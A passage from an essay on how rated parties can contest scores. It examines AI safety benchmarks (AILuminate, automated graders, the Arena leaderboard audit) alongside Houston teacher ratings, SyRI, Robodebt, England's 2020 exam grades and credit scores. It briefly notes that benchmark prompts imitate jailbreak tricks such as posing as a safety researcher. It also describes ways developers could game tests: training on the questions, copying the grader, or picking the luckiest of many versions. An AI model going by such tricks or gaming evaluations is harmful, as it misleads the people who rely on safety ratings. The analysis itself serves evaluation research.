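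A more technical objection concerns the choice of tricks in the fifth evaluation. Ghosh and colleagues describe an early study in which the company PRISM Eval found that tricks that worked well against one model often worked less well against others. Any fixed set of tricks will therefore favor some models over others, and a developer with a poor result could ask to see how the ranking changes when the rater leaves out each trick in turn.

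### Secret questions

Four of the index's evaluations are public, so a developer could train its model on the questions. EuroSafeAI deals with this by rewording public questions. MLCommons uses a hidden test set, whose questions it keeps secret.

AILuminate covers 12 types of hazard, from violent crime to privacy, with 1,000 official prompts for each. Half the prompts imitate a user who asks outright, and the other half imitate one who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps all 12,000 confidential, but it randomly drew another 12,000 from the same pool for developers to practise on. It also keeps secret which AI models make up its automated grader and how it combines their verdicts. A developer with a copy of the grader could build it into its product, block whatever it marked unsafe, and get a perfect score without making the model any safer.

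The grade compares a model's percentage of unsafe responses with that of a reference. The last column shows what this means if 1.2 per cent of the reference's responses are unsafe.

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe responses if the reference gives 1.2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 per cent, whatever the reference | Up to 0.1 per cent |
| Very Good | At most half the reference | Up to 0.6 per cent |
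| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference | 0.6 to 1.8 per cent |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference | 1.8 to 3.6 per cent |
| Poor | Three times the reference or more | 3.6 per cent or more |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the worse result of the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Suppose those two models give unsafe responses 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of the time, so the reference is 1.2 per cent. Northmere's chatbot gives 180 unsafe responses out of 12,000, or 1.5 per cent, and is graded Good. Then another company releases a small model that scores 0.7 per cent. Once MLCommons updates the reference to 0.7, Northmere's rate is more than twice the reference and its grade drops to Fair, although its chatbot hasn't changed. MLCommons wants standards to rise in this way, which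 is defensible, but Northmere could reasonably ask it to print the raw percentage next to the grade.

If the test questions were public, a good score might show only that a developer had prepared for them. But when the questions are hidden, outsiders cannot point out any that are ambiguous or repeated in slightly different words. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls any organisation that hides part of its testing a private evaluator, and by that definition a nonprofit like MLCommons requires as much trust as a commercial firm.

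The questions are also better hidden from some people than from others. When a rater tests a commercial model through its maker's service, every prompt goes to the maker's computers. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways the benchmark could fail. A large developer could therefore, in principle, read the secret questions in its own records, while journalists and makers of open-weight models that the rater runs itself could not.

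Raters can reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by releasing sample questions. Ghosh and colleagues say that a tenth of the practice prompts are public and the rest are available on request, although MLCommons describes all 12,000 as public on its website. The practice set is useful because it comes from the same pool as the official one. For a model with a true rate of 1.5 per cent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.3 percentage points between the two sets, provided the prompts are independent. A much better result on the practice set suggests that the developer trained on it, while a much better result on the official set suggests that the secret questions leaked. But samples can't show whether a particular official question is faulty.

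A rater can also publish questions once it stops using them. MLCommons has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set, and its contracts let it publish any prompt. A company's disputed grade might be out of date by the time MLCommons published the retired prompts, but a rater that expects outsiders to eventually read its questions has a reason to write them carefully.

The third option is to let a trusted outsider inspect the secret material. MLCommons' *Resources* describes a reliability analysis with UL Research Institutes, an American safety research organisation. The analysis is a questionnaire that lists ways a benchmark can fail and records which protections AILuminate has adopted. Every entry is dated 30 January 2015, presumably a slip for 2025. One of the institutes' researchers also co-wrote the benchmark's paper, so the review was not fully independent. A list of protections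 does not help a company with a specific complaint. Such a company needs someone more like the exam board's second examiner, who could read all 1,000 prompts on, say, defamation and report whether they were fair without revealing them to the company.

### Automated graders

A person who spent a minute on each response would need 200 hours to mark 12,000 responses from one model. Raters therefore use automated graders, and a developer should first ask how often the graders' marks match those given by people.

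For the Systemic Risk Index, Emmerson and colleagues measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two automated graders agreed with human markers at a kappa of between 0.78 and 0.82, about the same as the humans agreed with each other. If two markers each call 80 per cent of responses safe, they would agree on 68 per cent by chance, so a kappa of 0.8 means they agree on about 94 per cent.

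*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated graders did much worse. On 6,442 responses that people had checked, they were on average only slightly better than a coin toss at telling whether an attack on a model had succeeded. Both findings can be right, because developers usually validate graders on ordinary responses, whereas attacks can produce strange ones that look harmful to a grader but contain nothing dangerous. The graders in this study overestimated how often attacks worked, which made the models look less safe than they were. The Artificial Analysis evaluation that uses tricks is probably more exposed to this error than the ones that ask directly.

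A rater that has people mark a sample of the same responses can correct its total:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a grader calls 30 per cent of responses unsafe, and it wrongly flags 20 per cent of safe responses and correctly flags 90 per cent of unsafe ones, the true unsafe rate is about 14 per cent, or (30 − 20) / (90 − 20). A grader no better than a coin toss flags safe and unsafe responses at the same rate, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

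A competitor might also suspect a grader of favouring its own maker. Emmerson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna, made by OpenAI, and those two companies finished first and second. The graders' close agreement with human markers makes strong favouritism unlikely, but a single agreement figure could hide a slight bias. The team could settle this by publishing the figure for each rated company. Claude also refused to mark 12 of the sampled responses, so the rater needs a rule for refusals. MLCommons combines several models, partly so that no one grader can favour its own developer's systems.

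AILuminate's designers tuned its grader to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it raises a lot of false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade, but argue that the reference models suffer from the same bias, which largely offsets it. However, a shared error can still make the worse model look better than it is. Suppose Northmere's chatbot gave 60 unsafe responses out of 12,000 and the reference gave 24. With two and a half times as many as the reference, Northmere would deserve a Fair. If the grader also flags 1 per cent of safe responses, it adds about 120 to each total, making them 180 and 144, and Northmere gets a Good. But if Northmere's chatbot writes in a style that triggers false alarms twice as often, its total rises to about 300 and it gets a Fair again.

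Northmere could contest this by having a person re-mark the 180 flagged responses, which would take about three hours. The rater would have to reveal the 180 prompts, but it could then replace them with reserves. It should also have someone re-mark a random sample of the responses that the grader passed, or corrections will only help the company. Human markers can make mistakes too. A Stanford psychiatry lab working with MLCommons used specialists to find dangerous answers about suicide that ordinary markers might miss.

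### When nobody can repeat the test

A developer that contests a score will usually ask the rater to run the test again. By then the model, the grader and the questions may all have changed. Companies may update or withdraw commercial models, including any used as graders. Open-weight models are easier to retest because a downloaded copy stays the same.

Raters change the questions to improve them. Artificial Analysis plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks to its Safety Index. Such changes can affect scores considerably. When the company replaced three of the tests in its ranking of model capability, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, although no model had got worse.

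Two tests with the same name can also differ in substance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* uses results from HELM Safety, which sends HarmBench's 400 harmful requests to each model directly and scores the responses with its own classifier. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier. A developer could cite a good result from the direct version to dispute a bad one from the original, and both figures would be accurate.

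MLCommons requires anyone who publishes an AILuminate result to give the version number and to label results from retired versions obsolete. It also bars companies from advertising a grade for a system whose instructions or filters differ from those of the tested version. These rules stop companies from relying on old grades, but they don't help a company that thinks its old grade was wrong.

Keeping the responses makes a score easier to check. Stanford has released each model's individual responses to HarmBench, 32,400 of them from 81 models. Anyone can check whether the classifier marked a response correctly, even if the model no longer exists. Stored responses can't show whether the model would usually have answered that way. For that, the rater would have had to ask each question several times and keep all the answers, together with the date, the settings and the version of the grader.

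### Scores inside other scores

Grading errors become a bigger problem when one rater uses another's results, as the Future of Life Institute does in its area for current harms. Suppose Stanford's classifier wrongly marks 20 of a company's 400 HarmBench responses as unsafe. The HarmBench result falls by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average of HELM Safety's five tests falls by 0.01. The institute's reviewers then see that average as one of the area's nine indicators.

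The company could prove the 20 mistakes to Stanford, but it couldn't show that they had affected its grade from the institute. Google DeepMind had the same problem with the wrong average on its sheet. A correction from Stanford after the institute's June cut-off would also have to wait for the next edition. Some outside results, such as the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, are themselves composites, so a company would have another layer of scoring to trace.

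A version change in one score can also affect other scores that use it, for example through EuroSafeAI's capability control. Suppose a model has a safety score of 70, and its capability figure falls from 73 to 50 only because Artificial Analysis has changed its tests. With the control at 0.5, the combined score rises from about 43 to 59, which a reader could easily mistake for an improvement in safety. A rater that uses outside results should at least say which version it used and promise to recalculate when the source corrects an error.

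### How outsiders challenged the Arena leaderboard

The best-documented challenge to a test-based ranking concerns Arena, also known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which measures users' preferences rather than safety. Anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates ratings from these votes, so a model can score well by answering requests that a safe model would refuse.

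Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. In late 2024, Cohere's staff noticed that Arena showed one of their open-weight models to voters less often than commercial models. They asked the organisers about this, who soon published a policy promising consistent treatment. Cohere's staff thought the differences continued, so they and academic colleagues analysed 2 million votes on 243 models.

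"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena let companies test unreleased versions under false names and publish only the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If luck affects each result, the best of many results is too high on average, even when all the versions are equally good. The paper also counted 205 models that Arena had in effect stopped showing to voters, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

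They then submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the site without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena correctly replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. But luck alone had separated the copies by four places, and a company allowed to keep only the better result would gain from it. Arena had a stronger objection to the claim that private testing could add 100 points, which came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, which can't both follow from the same assumptions. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking as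 new votes came in.

Arena also said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any company could test privately, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. In an earlier, shorter reply, it had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison found that reply disappointing because it skipped over the paper's point that publishing one score out of 27 lets a company pick the luckiest.

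Fresh votes after release remove the effect of luck, but a company still gains by choosing the version that Arena's voters like best. The two sides disagree about what the leaderboard is for. Arena thinks that helping companies find their best model is good, while Singh and colleagues think that companies learn to please Arena's voters without making better models.

LMArena (2025) changed some of its rules. Under the policy it published in September, it marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, lists retired models publicly and logs changes of method. Of the team's five recommendations, it adopted only the list of retired models in full. It did not agree to publish every private result, to limit private versions to a fixed number such as three, or to retire open and commercial models at equal rates. It still shows higher-scoring models to voters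 more often.

Cohere's team had advantages that a critic of a safety score may lack. Arena publishes part of its data, anyone can use the site and watch which models appear, and Cohere could submit its own models. Cohere also had the staff to analyse 2 million votes.

Developers could also test many versions of a model on safety tests. According to AILuminate's questionnaire, MLCommons had not adopted a strict limit on how many evaluations a developer may have. AILuminate is so long that luck would make little difference. A model that truly gives unsafe responses 1.5 per cent of the time could expect its best result out of ten to be no lower than about 1.3 per cent. On a test with 1,000 prompts, a model with a true rate of 20 per cent could have a best result out of ten of about 18 per cent. Choosing among versions that really differ could matter much more. A rater could discourage this by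 publishing every result, as Singh and colleagues asked Arena to do.

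## Checking the calculation: scores in public administration

Cohere had the access and the staff to investigate Arena's leaderboard. People scored by a public body usually can't investigate their scores in that way, and they may lose a job, a benefit or a university place because of a bad one. They can sometimes take the public body to court, so judges and official inquiries have had to work out what a person needs to check a score.

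### Houston's teachers

From the 2011–12 school year, the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers partly on their students' progress in standardised tests. The software company SAS calculated these ratings with a value-added model called EVAAS, which credits teachers with how much their students improve, whatever level they started from. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), described the method in outline:

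1. SAS compares the average growth in the test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course.
2. It divides the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.
3. It puts the teacher in one of five bands, from "well above" for an index of 2 or more to "well below" for anything lower than −2.

The real calculation has many more layers, but in its simplest form the index is:

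index = (growth of the teacher's students − average growth in the state) / standard error

Suppose students across Texas gained 20 points on average and one teacher's students gained 17. With a standard error of 1.51, her index is −1.99 and she is rated "below", but with a standard error of 1.49, it is −2.01 and she is rated "well below". The teachers' expert told the court that there is no meaningful difference between the two results, but the consequences could be very different. The district classed teachers as ineffective if they scored below −2, and it aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of them. In the three school years from 2011 to 2014, it removed 20, 24 and 25 per cent of them.

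Texas law let teachers facing dismissal bring a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses and argue their case before the district's board, but they could not check the score itself. SAS kept its equations and software secret, even from the district, which never audited the results. The district gave teachers a general description of the method and a list of their students, and admitted that no one could reproduce a score from these. The teachers' expert also failed to reproduce a score, despite having far more access than any teacher.

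Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect a quick correction. The district said SAS would have to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which would cost money and might change everyone else's results. The judge, Stephen Smith, was more worried about this "house-of-cards fragility" than about the cost. If each score depends on all the others, a teacher needs the data behind all of them to check her own. Northmere would have a similar problem under min-max scaling if its rater got a rival's refusal rate wrong.

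### Why due process required a way to check

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Smith first concluded that the teachers had property at stake, because a teacher under contract has a legally protected interest in keeping the job and the district's removal targets put that interest at real risk.

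Smith then considered how much process the district owed the teachers. An earlier ruling entitled teachers facing dismissal to learn the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. He also relied on a case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine and then destroyed the samples. The controllers knew how the laboratory worked and had cross-examined its director, but the appeals court still found the dismissals unfair because the controllers could not run their own tests without the samples. Smith concluded that the teachers must likewise have a chance to test the accuracy of their scores. He thought their case was stronger in one respect, because chemists agree on how to detect cocaine but scholars disagree on how to measure good teaching.

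The district had three main answers. It argued that teachers have no constitutional right to reproduce a score to the last decimal place, but Smith replied that a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. It said that the score was only one factor in a dismissal, which he found impossible to believe given the removal targets. Its best argument was that due process doesn't allow teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the district still had to meet its own duties. The remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

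This reasoning is narrow, because by accuracy Smith meant only that SAS had correctly applied its own method to the right data. The teachers also argued that the method was a poor measure of teaching, and they lost. On that question the Constitution requires only some rational connection between the score and the district's goal, and the teachers' own expert had accepted that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. They also lost a complaint that supervisors had to bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores. By analogy, Northmere could demand to check the 38 per cent for outside testing but could not dispute the decision to give it half the weight.

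In May 2017, Smith ruled only that this claim could go to trial. The district had dropped its contract with SAS in 2016, and it settled in October 2017, three years after the teachers sued and six years after it began using the scores. According to AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals and pay $237,000 in legal costs. American School & University, in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), reported that the district would stop using the system altogether. Neither account mentions recalculating old scores.

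The case supports the premise that a challenger has to trace a score back to its inputs to show an error, at least an error in the calculation. It is weaker evidence about complexity, because secrecy stopped the teachers first. They also won without proving that any score was wrong, because their lawsuit challenged how the district used the scores.

### The Dutch fraud score

In the Netherlands, people often did not know they had been scored for fraud risk. A law in force from January 2014 let the government use a system called SyRI to combine records from several agencies and look for welfare and tax fraud. SyRI could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts and education. The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), reconstructed the scoring method from what the government was willing to disclose. Each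 warning sign, or risk indicator, was worth a number of points, and rarer signs were worth more. If a person's total reached a cut-off, analysts at a government inspectorate reviewed the case and decided whether to issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating.

During the passage of the law, the government gave a few examples of warning signs, including a bank balance that grows very fast in a year and a person with several lock-up garages who registers several vehicles in a short time. Suppose the balance is worth 4 points, the garages and vehicles 6, and the cut-off is 10. A woman who has just inherited her father's savings, garages and cars would reach the cut-off. She could clear this up in a single phone call, but only if she knew about the report and what had triggered it.

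The law did not require anyone to tell people that they were named in a SyRI risk report. The government announced each SyRI project in its official gazette, and people could ask whether the register of risk reports contained their name. The government kept the indicators, the points and the data used in each project secret, saying that people might otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It did not show them to the judges either. The claimants suspected a self-learning system, while the government described a "simple decision tree" that compared existing records. The court said it could not verify the government's description, though it accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI was not using self-learning methods at the time.

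Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and an association of psychotherapists' practices brought the case to judgment. Two writers had joined as individuals, but the court found their claims inadmissible. People can't contest a score they don't know about, so whether the law lets groups sue matters a great deal for secret scores.

They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and lets a state interfere with it only for a legitimate aim, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. The law failed on proportionality because its use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. It also could not rule out bias against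 poor people or immigrants, and the government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The analysts' review did not reassure the court, because the way they chose cases was also secret.

The law might have survived with its fraud-scoring model and indicators still secret if it had required strong outside review. The court objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate" for it, and pointed out that no independent third party reviewed a project before it began. The same reasoning supports letting an independent examiner read a safety benchmark's hidden questions.

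In February 2020, nearly two years after the claimants sued and six years after the law took effect, the court declared the SyRI provisions not binding on the groups and the people they represented. But it refused to make the government disclose the model, saying that an administrative court could deal with that request. Nobody in the case learned whether any individual's score had been right. The government said the model was simple enough for people to follow, so SyRI weakens the premise that scores can't be traced because the models are too complex.

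### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a formula that a child could apply. The amount of a welfare payment depended on what the person earned in each fortnight, which recipients had to report. From July 2015, an automated system took each person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with those reports:

assumed fortnightly income = income in the period / number of fortnights in the period

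A student who stays on a café's payroll all year might earn $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claim no benefit. For the other 13 she studies, earns nothing, reports this and claims benefit. Her income for the year is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed it, and sends her a debt of $2,600 although she owes nothing. Students were especially likely to have uneven earnings like these. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the later royal commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

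Recipients could object as soon as the system contacted them. According to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), they received a letter stating that the tax office's information differed from theirs and asking them to confirm or update their income. If they did not send enough to explain the difference, such as payslips or bank statements, the system treated the average as correct and raised a debt.

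To disprove income she never had, the student would therefore have to find payslips from a café that might have closed. The royal commission's report, in a passage reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of expecting this for periods up to five years back, when nobody had warned people to keep the evidence. The department had shifted the work of proving a debt to people less able to do it, even though it had the power to request or compel the documents itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia noted in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

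On this basis the government wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The average amount recovered was just under $2,000, a large sum for someone on benefits but rarely enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

### Why winning an appeal didn't stop the scheme

Some recipients challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. It accepted averaging in another 114, but the royal commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister responsible recalled that in March 2017 the tribunal member Terry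 Carney gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful.

The department neither appealed against Carney's decisions nor changed its method. Without an appeal, no court ruled on averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not cite them. A recipient's successful appeal could therefore end that person's debt while the system kept sending out others. Danielle Citron's argument that one correction benefits everybody who comes later holds only if the organisation applies the correction to everybody.

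In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It then withdrew the debts and promised refunds. In June 2021, the court approved a further settlement of $112 million. The judge, Bernard Murphy, saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

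A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, then released thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen. Some showed that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging in 2014, before the scheme started. With this evidence the claimants could allege deliberate or reckless misuse of office. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a different judge replaced the 2021 settlement orders and approved up to $548.5 million more. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. The last payments are due by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

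Robodebt shows that even a simple formula can be hard to challenge when the person scored has to disprove the result. Complexity may or may not add to the difficulty, but simplifying a score clearly isn't enough to make it easy to challenge. The tribunal cases also weaken the premise that a challenger must show an error. Recipients could win whatever they had earned in a particular fortnight, because averaging did not prove that they owed anything.

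The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review and a plain explanation of the process, and that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, and a halt to debt collection while someone disputes the debt. Because agencies had ignored tribunal rulings, it recommended that they bring important ones to the attention of senior officials and that the tribunal's successor publish them. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law to govern how the public service uses automated decisions.

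### England's 2020 exam grades

England's government abandoned its calculated exam grades within four days of issuing them. The pandemic had forced it to cancel the 2020 exams, including A-levels, which largely decide who gets into university. Each school submitted the grade it thought each student would have achieved and ranked its students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, feared teachers would be too generous, so it used a statistical model for most grades. The model took a school's recent results in a subject, adjusted them for the current students' earlier exam results, and predicted how many students should get each grade. It then assigned those grades in the order the school had ranked its students.

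If the model predicted two As in a class of 20, the student ranked third got a B, even if her teacher was sure that she deserved an A. This could happen even when the calculation was correct. Teachers' grades stood in very small classes, which helped private schools because they have more such classes. When students received their A-level results on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed.

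Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on the same day, so students had much more information than Houston's teachers. But only schools could appeal, and mainly over wrong data or procedural mistakes. A student could not dispute the rank her teacher gave her. Ministers had promised that mock exam results would count as grounds for appeal, but Ofqual published the rules on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Students had no way to object that the model treated them unfairly if its calculations were correct.

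They objected in public instead, with protests and threats of legal action. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government gave every student the teacher's grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. The change came too late for some students who had already lost their university places. It also raised the share of top A-level grades from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third. The episode weakens the premise that a challenger has to trace a result back to its inputs, since students defeated the whole method without anyone recalculating their individual grades.

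Publishing the exam grading method probably helped, because statisticians and journalists could see almost at once that it favoured small classes. But timing may have mattered more, because hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Robodebt letters went out over four years to people who mostly didn't know one another and often felt ashamed. AI safety scores are like the exam grades in this respect, because all the companies see their results at once and can discuss them with each other.

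### When the rated party is a company

Teachers, welfare recipients and students were individuals facing the state, often with their livelihood or education at stake, whereas an AI company that drops from a C+ to a C loses some reputation. The Fourteenth Amendment restrains public bodies, so it would not require a private rater such as the Future of Life Institute to disclose its files, and a company has no property right in a good grade. Article 8 protects private life, and data-protection rights against scoring likewise belong to people.

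The legal position could change if a public authority adopted a private score. Suppose a government cancelled Northmere's contract because of a poor grade on a benchmark with secret questions and a secret grader. If Northmere had a protected interest in the contract, the Houston teachers' case would give it a strong argument against the cancellation. The benchmark's owner could keep its secrets, but the government might not be able to rely on the grade. American insurers already sue over Medicare plan ratings, which a federal agency produces. The workshop reported by Lawfare recommended that government contracts require systems to be contestable, and that contractors not be allowed to use trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge.

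The burden of proof also works differently for companies. Robodebt was unjust partly because the state could obtain the records and the recipients often couldn't. With AI safety scores the position is usually reversed, since the company has the test results and the rater can't demand them. It is fair to ask a company to produce a safety policy that it says it has. But raters still risk misreading silence, as Robodebt did when it treated people who didn't reply as having earned the money. A rater that gives a company zero when it finds no evidence should make clear that the score doesn't mean it found evidence of bad conduct.

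Smaller stakes also justify less procedure, since American courts weigh both what a person stands to lose and the cost of a safeguard. A hearing for every disputed grade would be too expensive for most raters. Letting a company check the calculation is much cheaper when the rater already has the figures in a spreadsheet. The unrounded area scores for all nine companies in the institute's July index come to 54 numbers.

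## Reasons and disputes: credit scores

A consumer credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a debt. Private companies calculate most of these scores with secret formulas, so a borrower is in much the same position as Houston's teachers were. But since the 1970s, American law has given borrowers a way to challenge a refusal of credit. A borrower still can't see the formula, but she can see the data that went into it and learn roughly what counted against her.

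### One refused applicant

FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, rates people from 300 to 850. It doesn't publish its formula, but it does publish the weights of five categories: payment history (35 per cent), amounts owed (30), length of credit history (15), new credit (10) and the mix of types of credit (10). FICO says these weights describe the general population and the balance differs from person to person.

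Suppose an invented applicant, Ruth Adler, wants a car loan, and the lender turns her down because of a FICO score of 648. Two federal laws, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, determine what the lender has to tell her. Its notice must state the score, the range of possible scores, the credit bureau that supplied the report, and the main reasons, usually no more than four. The lender can't simply say that she missed its pass mark. Adler's notice gives these reasons:

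1. a serious late payment
2. balances too high compared with her credit limits
3. accounts opened too recently
4. too many recent applications for credit

The notice also tells her that she has 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of her file. When it arrives, she finds that the late payment belongs to another woman with the same name. The file also lists the limit on one of her cards as $2,000 instead of $5,000. She owes $1,800 on it, so she appears to be using 90 per cent of her limit when she is using 36 per cent.

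Adler can dispute both entries. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. It must pass the dispute on to the company that reported the entry, and correct or delete anything that turns out to be wrong or that it can't verify. This last rule puts the risk of missing records on the bureau. Robodebt put that risk on recipients, treating income as real unless they could disprove it. If Adler wins, she can have the bureau notify the lenders that received her report in the previous six months. If she loses, she can add a short statement to her file.

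Reasons 3 and 4 are true, so Adler has nothing to dispute there. She also has no right to argue that recent applications shouldn't count, that 35 per cent is too much for payment history, or that the lender's pass mark is too high. She can't work out whether the two mistakes cost her the loan, since the formula is secret and the notice doesn't have to state the pass mark. The lender doesn't have to reconsider after a correction, so she may have to apply again, which puts another application on her file.

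### How often files are wrong

The best American figures, now old, come from a study that the Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their reports from the three national credit bureaus, and 26 per cent found at least one error that could have mattered to a lender. Disputes led to a changed report for 21 per cent of participants, or about four in five of those who disputed. The score changed for 13 per cent of participants, and for about 5 per cent it rose enough to put them in a better risk category.

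So most of the errors people found did not affect how a lender would treat them, but 5 per cent of American borrowers is millions of people. The participants also had expert help that Ruth Adler would not have. In 2015, the commission followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not fully succeeded. Of these, 84 still believed their reports contained an error, and half of the 84 planned to give up.

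People who complain to a regulator have not always done better. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises the credit bureaus, reported in January 2022 that the three companies had granted relief in less than 2 per cent of the 2021 complaints it covered, down from nearly 25 per cent in 2019. The companies blamed bulk complaints from firms that charge people to clean up their credit records. That may explain part of the fall, but the share of justified complaints is unlikely to have shrunk by more than nine-tenths in two years.

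In Germany, the research institute iff asked 100 banks and online retailers about unjustified refusals. It names wrong information, such as a paid bill listed as a default, and a missing credit history as typical causes. A dispute can correct the wrong entry but cannot supply a missing history, a problem that mostly affects young people and immigrants.

### How a lender picks the reasons

The list of reasons also depends on the method used to choose them. The official commentary on the American rules accepts several methods, including two that compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants.

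Suppose a second lender scores Adler with its own points system. She gets 60 points for payment history, while applicants who just passed average 80 and all applicants average 95. She gets 40 for amounts owed, while those who just passed average 65 and all applicants average 70. Compared with those who just passed, she is 25 points short on amounts owed and 20 short on payment history, so amounts owed comes first in her list of reasons. Compared with all applicants, she is 35 short on payment history and 30 short on amounts owed, so the order reverses. Both lists are lawful and accurate. If more than four factors count against an applicant, the choice of method can also determine which ones she isn't told about.

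The commentary lets a lender give a brief reason, such as "length of residence," without saying that the applicant's residence was too short. But the lender must disclose a factor that it actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how that factor relates to repaying a loan. This at least bars the lender from replacing an embarrassing reason with a plausible one.

### When producing a score counts as a decision

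Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can generally give their own view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 15, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, could try to get around this by saying that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In case C-634/21 before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

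The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank or other customer relies heavily on it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation, and it noted that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. It also pointed out that, on SCHUFA's reading, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation it couldn't give, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain. *Neuer Schufa-Score*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the Court regarded such scoring as prohibited in principle when banks give it a decisive role, so it needs a legal basis and safeguards.

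Companies don't have these rights, but the argument about the gap applies well to AI safety scores. If a government bought AI models based on their ranking in a safety index, its purchasing officers couldn't tell a rejected developer why its model had scored badly. Only the rater could explain the score, and it would be reasonable to expect it to.

### What an explanation has to contain

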